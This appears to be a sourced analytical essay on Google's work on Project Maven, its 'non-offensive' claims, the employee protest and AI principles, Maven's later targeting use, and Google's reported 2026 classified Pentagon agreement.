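In a March 2026 podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson said that Cukor wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, though others on the Maven team disagreed with him (Bateman and Manson, 2026). A user would click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target the object. Google was meant to build this "kind of Google Earth for war". Once it was clear that Google would not renew its contract, Cukor phoned Palantir and pitched the idea, which became Maven Smart System.

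Manson's account closely matches the 2018 emails on the map and the clicking. The targeting appears only in her account of what Cukor wanted, while the published descriptions of the emails present the tool as surveillance. None of these accounts reports that Google delivered a finished version. Google seems to have built detection and some tracking, and worked on the interface, but only planned the city-wide tool.

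### Afghanistan, and after Google left

Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported its work there until the contract ended in 2019, but he gives no figures for how well they performed. The early results from Somalia are a poor guide to their performance, because the technology had since improved and the Somali models were probably not Google's.

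According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google left, with a different company maintaining them. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers with some code to run it, and because TensorFlow is open source, Google had no easy way to restrict later use of its models. C4ISRNET pointed out that once the Pentagon had a trainable algorithm, it could keep refining it.

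Google helped with the handover. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained around the beginning of March, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. The company would run some of the work on Google's "off-the-shelf" cloud, using basic computing and none of Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. Walker called the expiring deal "our image-recognition contract", which was plainer than the description Google had given the press a year earlier.

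The company that maintained the algorithms was probably Xnor.ai, an AI startup. Kraus does not name it, but he writes that Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition* reports the same about Xnor.ai, citing a person familiar with the matter. GeekWire put the purchase price at about $200 million and said Xnor.ai had reportedly worked on Maven with Clarifai. Walker may also have meant Xnor.ai, but his email did not name the company, and by late March 2019 The Intercept was linking Maven to another firm, the defence startup Anduril.

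## Whether the work was "non-offensive"

Google's staff worried about how the Maven deal would look months before the company described it in public. According to The New York Times, Fei-Fei Li urged colleagues in the September 2017 emails to present it as ordinary cloud computing and avoid mentioning AI. In a passage that The Intercept published, she feared that reporters would decide Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons". She also wanted to protect the "very positive images" of AI that she and Greene had been promoting to business customers.

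When the emails came out, Li told the Times that working on any project she thought would weaponise AI was deeply against her principles. That is compatible with what she wrote in 2017, because she could have thought the work harmless and still expected bad press. But her advice would have hidden the fact that the Pentagon was buying AI.

When the story broke in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said in a statement that the company's AI technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only" (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). In April, Firstpost reported, a spokesperson went further and told reporters that Google's part was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes". Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons".

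Google never defined "non-offensive". The word could mean that the software controlled no weapon, that a person checked its output, or that its output did not contribute to strikes. Greene's assurances covered only control of the drones and their weapons. Most people who read "non-offensive uses only" would also have assumed that the work had nothing to do with strikes.

### Control of weapons

The published evidence supports Greene's assurances. The initial tasks in Work's memo and Google's timeline all involved spotting and following objects. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, spoke to people familiar with the partly classified programme and reported that the algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. No published account contradicts this.

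Cukor's remark in July 2017 about helping "weapon systems to detect objects" is probably not the exception it sounds like, because the US Air Force uses "weapon system" loosely, even for its network for analysing intelligence.

### Human review

In an interview on 16 November 2017, which the military journal OTH (2018) published the following April, Shanahan said that he was careful with the word "automate" and that AI would not replace analysts. He expected them to keep staring at the screen for the first couple of months while the algorithm tracked the same objects. So people probably looked at most of what the early software marked.

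Analysts could check what the software failed to mark only by also watching the rest of the picture. They could still do that with ordinary drone video, but not with wide-area imagery. Shanahan called AI essential for Gorgon Stare, the camera system that films whole towns, because analysts "cannot possibly look at the entire scene".

He also said that four start-ups were writing algorithms from the same data, while "one of the best big known internet data companies" was working on the wide-area problem. He didn't name the company, but it was almost certainly Google. Human review was therefore a weaker safeguard for Google's part of Maven than for the start-ups'. An analyst could dismiss a false mark on a shed but might never learn about a person the software had overlooked.

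### From a detection to a strike

A detection can contribute to a strike without the software controlling anything. An analyst confirms that the detected object is a vehicle, someone works out its location, and intelligence staff combine that with other intelligence. A commander then decides whether to attack.

Shanahan himself linked the project to targeting while Google was working on it. He told OTH that analysts already had boxes and confidence levels on their screens but needed the objects' positions on a map, which "will allow for targeting and other operational activities". This statement is the best evidence on the question, and he made it four months before Google's role became public, when he had no protest to answer. Later in the interview he listed targeting among the things his team would get to after solving the video problem, so he may have seen it as a next step rather than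 something the first algorithms already did.

Other accounts point the same way:

- The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders to help analysts interpret drone imagery "to better target bombing strikes" against ISIS. The wording is The Intercept's own, not a quotation from a tender document.
- The people who told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms chose no targets also said that the software helped analysts "narrow their focus on potential targets".
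- The Department of Defense illustrated its July 2017 article on Maven with a photograph of its air operations centre in Qatar. The caption credits the intelligence division there with providing the "threat and targeting picture" for air operations across the region. A stock caption is weak evidence about Maven, but it does show how closely the military links intelligence work to targeting.

Work had also promised in his memo to "enhance military decision-making", and in a bombing campaign some of those decisions are about whom to bomb. Nobody could reasonably have denied that Maven as a whole would contribute to strikes.

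It is unclear whether Google's own detections ever contributed to a strike. The military used its algorithms in Afghanistan, where US forces were carrying out air strikes, but no published account traces a strike to one of them. The phrase "specifically scoped" suggests that the contract limited what the Pentagon could do with the software, and any such clause should be among the 5,000 pages that the department has refused to release. But the phrase may have meant only that Google's task was object recognition, which would not have limited how the military used the results.

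Greene came close to conceding the point in June 2018, when she wrote on Google's blog that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". She was writing about Google's cloud and AI in general, but the same was true of Maven, and that lack of control is hard to reconcile with "non-offensive uses only".

### The employees' letter

*Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees signed the letter to Pichai, and UPI noted that they included dozens of senior engineers. In the text that IT-Online reproduced, they accepted that Greene's assurances ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", and they did not accuse her of lying. But they wrote that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to help fly drones and launch weapons once Google had delivered the software.

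They rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, arguing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to others. They objected to military surveillance as well as to "potentially lethal outcomes", and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

The argument about later use is too broad on its own, because an army can also use maps, email and spreadsheets to plan an attack, and few people would call those products offensive. Maven differed because Google was adapting its software for military analysts in a war. The employees wrote only that the technology "could" assist with strikes, which was more cautious than what Shanahan had already said.

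### Arguments for doing the work

The best defence of Maven is that software that detects more could prevent some of the civilian deaths that armies cause by mistake. Greene made a version of this argument in June 2018, when, according to GeekWire, she wrote that the contract involved "low-res object identification" and that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

The Maven team believed it too. According to Kraus, Cukor gave some suppliers a book about civilians who rescued Yazidi women abducted by ISIS, and he thought AI might have provided the intelligence for a US rescue mission. Another important member of the team, who had seen American forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

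One team member went further and blamed Google's resistance for civilian deaths. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians without any assistance from Maven. The team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have been alive if the project's effort to apply AI to drone video had not been delayed.

That is possible but not very convincing. The Air Force inspector general's review found that the people running the operation had followed a white car for hours and misread innocent behaviour as preparation for an attack. An object detector would have correctly labelled the car as a car, but it would not have corrected that mistake. It might have helped with another failure by detecting the child whom the video showed at the site about two minutes before the launch. But Google's contract had ended more than two years earlier and other companies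 had worked on Maven since, so it's difficult to blame Google for what the drone lacked that day.

"People always say it will save lives," a Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson. "And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. Faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

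Even if the civilian-protection argument is right, it counts against the "non-offensive" label, because software can make strikes more careful only if people use it when deciding on strikes. Using it to warn troops about a roadside bomb would save lives without contributing to an attack, but using it to help protect civilians near a target would make it part of the targeting.

Defenders also stressed that people still chose the targets. This matters morally because a person remained accountable for each decision. It also addresses a fear that some employees seem to have had. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues "heard drones", thought of "automatic target recognition" and were soon thinking of targeted killing. But human control doesn't resolve the objection in the letter, whose signatories worried about helping people use force as well as about machines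 that might use it alone.

Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued that a refusal would not keep AI out of war. He told the Center that the department would go ahead with "somebody who is far less capable", and that the resulting mistakes could put young soldiers in danger. He was right that the work would continue, as more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take it over after Google announced its withdrawal. His is a serious argument for accepting the contract, but it is irrelevant to whether Google described the contract accurately.

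### The decision to leave

At a staff meeting in April 2018, Greene said she was sorry that Google had signed the Maven contract without ethical principles in place, according to a Defense One report relayed by Meyer. She promised the company would take on no more such work until it had some. About a dozen employees resigned over the project. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019.

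The withdrawal alarmed the Pentagon. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," an official wrote in a 28 June internal memo obtained by the Center for Public Integrity.

Google published its AI principles on 7 June (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The company promised not to build weapons or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

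These rules might not have kept Google out of Maven. Peter Asaro, a New School professor who had helped write an open letter against the contract, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that countries dispute the norms on drone surveillance, and that whether the rules barred such work depended on interpretation. The words "principal purpose" and "directly" could also allow a tool that helps analysts find vehicles. Google worked on Maven for nine more months after adopting the principles and said it would finish the job in a way consistent with them, so it apparently did not think they required it to stop at once.

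### Maven becomes a targeting system

The clearest link between Maven and strikes dates from after Google left. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, could help with targeting. By May 2022 the corps was using it to send Ukraine "points of interest", a euphemism for possible Russian targets. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Gen. Chris Donahue, who had commanded the corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

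This evidence alone does not show what Google's software did in 2017 or 2018. Another company built the platform, and work on Google's algorithms had stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought the firm maintaining them. Those algorithms may never have been part of the system the corps used. But Maven Smart System still relied on object detections, with a map and a targeting process built around them, much as Shanahan had anticipated in 2017. The officer's description also shows that human review can become minimal when people trust the software and have many targets to get through.

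### From the 2018 pledge to the 2026 agreement

Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its public website in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). That July, Google was one of four AI companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, according to records Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

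Google still turned some work down. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a Pentagon competition to build swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported.

In April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that without such a refusal, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google still signed an agreement allowing the military to use its Gemini models on classified networks.

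The known terms come mainly from The Information. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them, but a source confirmed the central "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). If the reports are right, the agreement differs sharply from the 2018 pledge.

| | AI principles, June 2018 | Classified agreement, April 2026, as reported |
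|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build technology mainly meant to injure people | The military "should not" use the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | The military "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Who decides | Google, when it chooses its work | The government, within the law, with no veto for Google |
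| Safety filters | Not covered | Google must help adjust them if the government asks |

The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) quotes the deal's clause on autonomous weapons, which covers such weapons, "including target selection", only where there is no appropriate human oversight and control. On a plain reading, the clause lets Google's AI help select targets as long as a person supervises. In 2018, Maven's defenders had pointed out that its algorithms did not select targets.

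Even this limit may have little legal force. Experts told Nolan that the "should not" wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

Google no longer calls its military work non-offensive. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company was "proud" to support national security, and listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and infrastructure defence as examples. Most of these uses are uncontroversial, but the reported terms allow many others.

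The company also denies having abandoned its values. Turner, a researcher who had fought the agreement from inside, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted its AI principles "haven't changed". Unionised DeepMind employees evidently disagreed, and in May they asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026).

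In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified agreement. The following month Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had resigned from DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and acceptable-use policy, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report.
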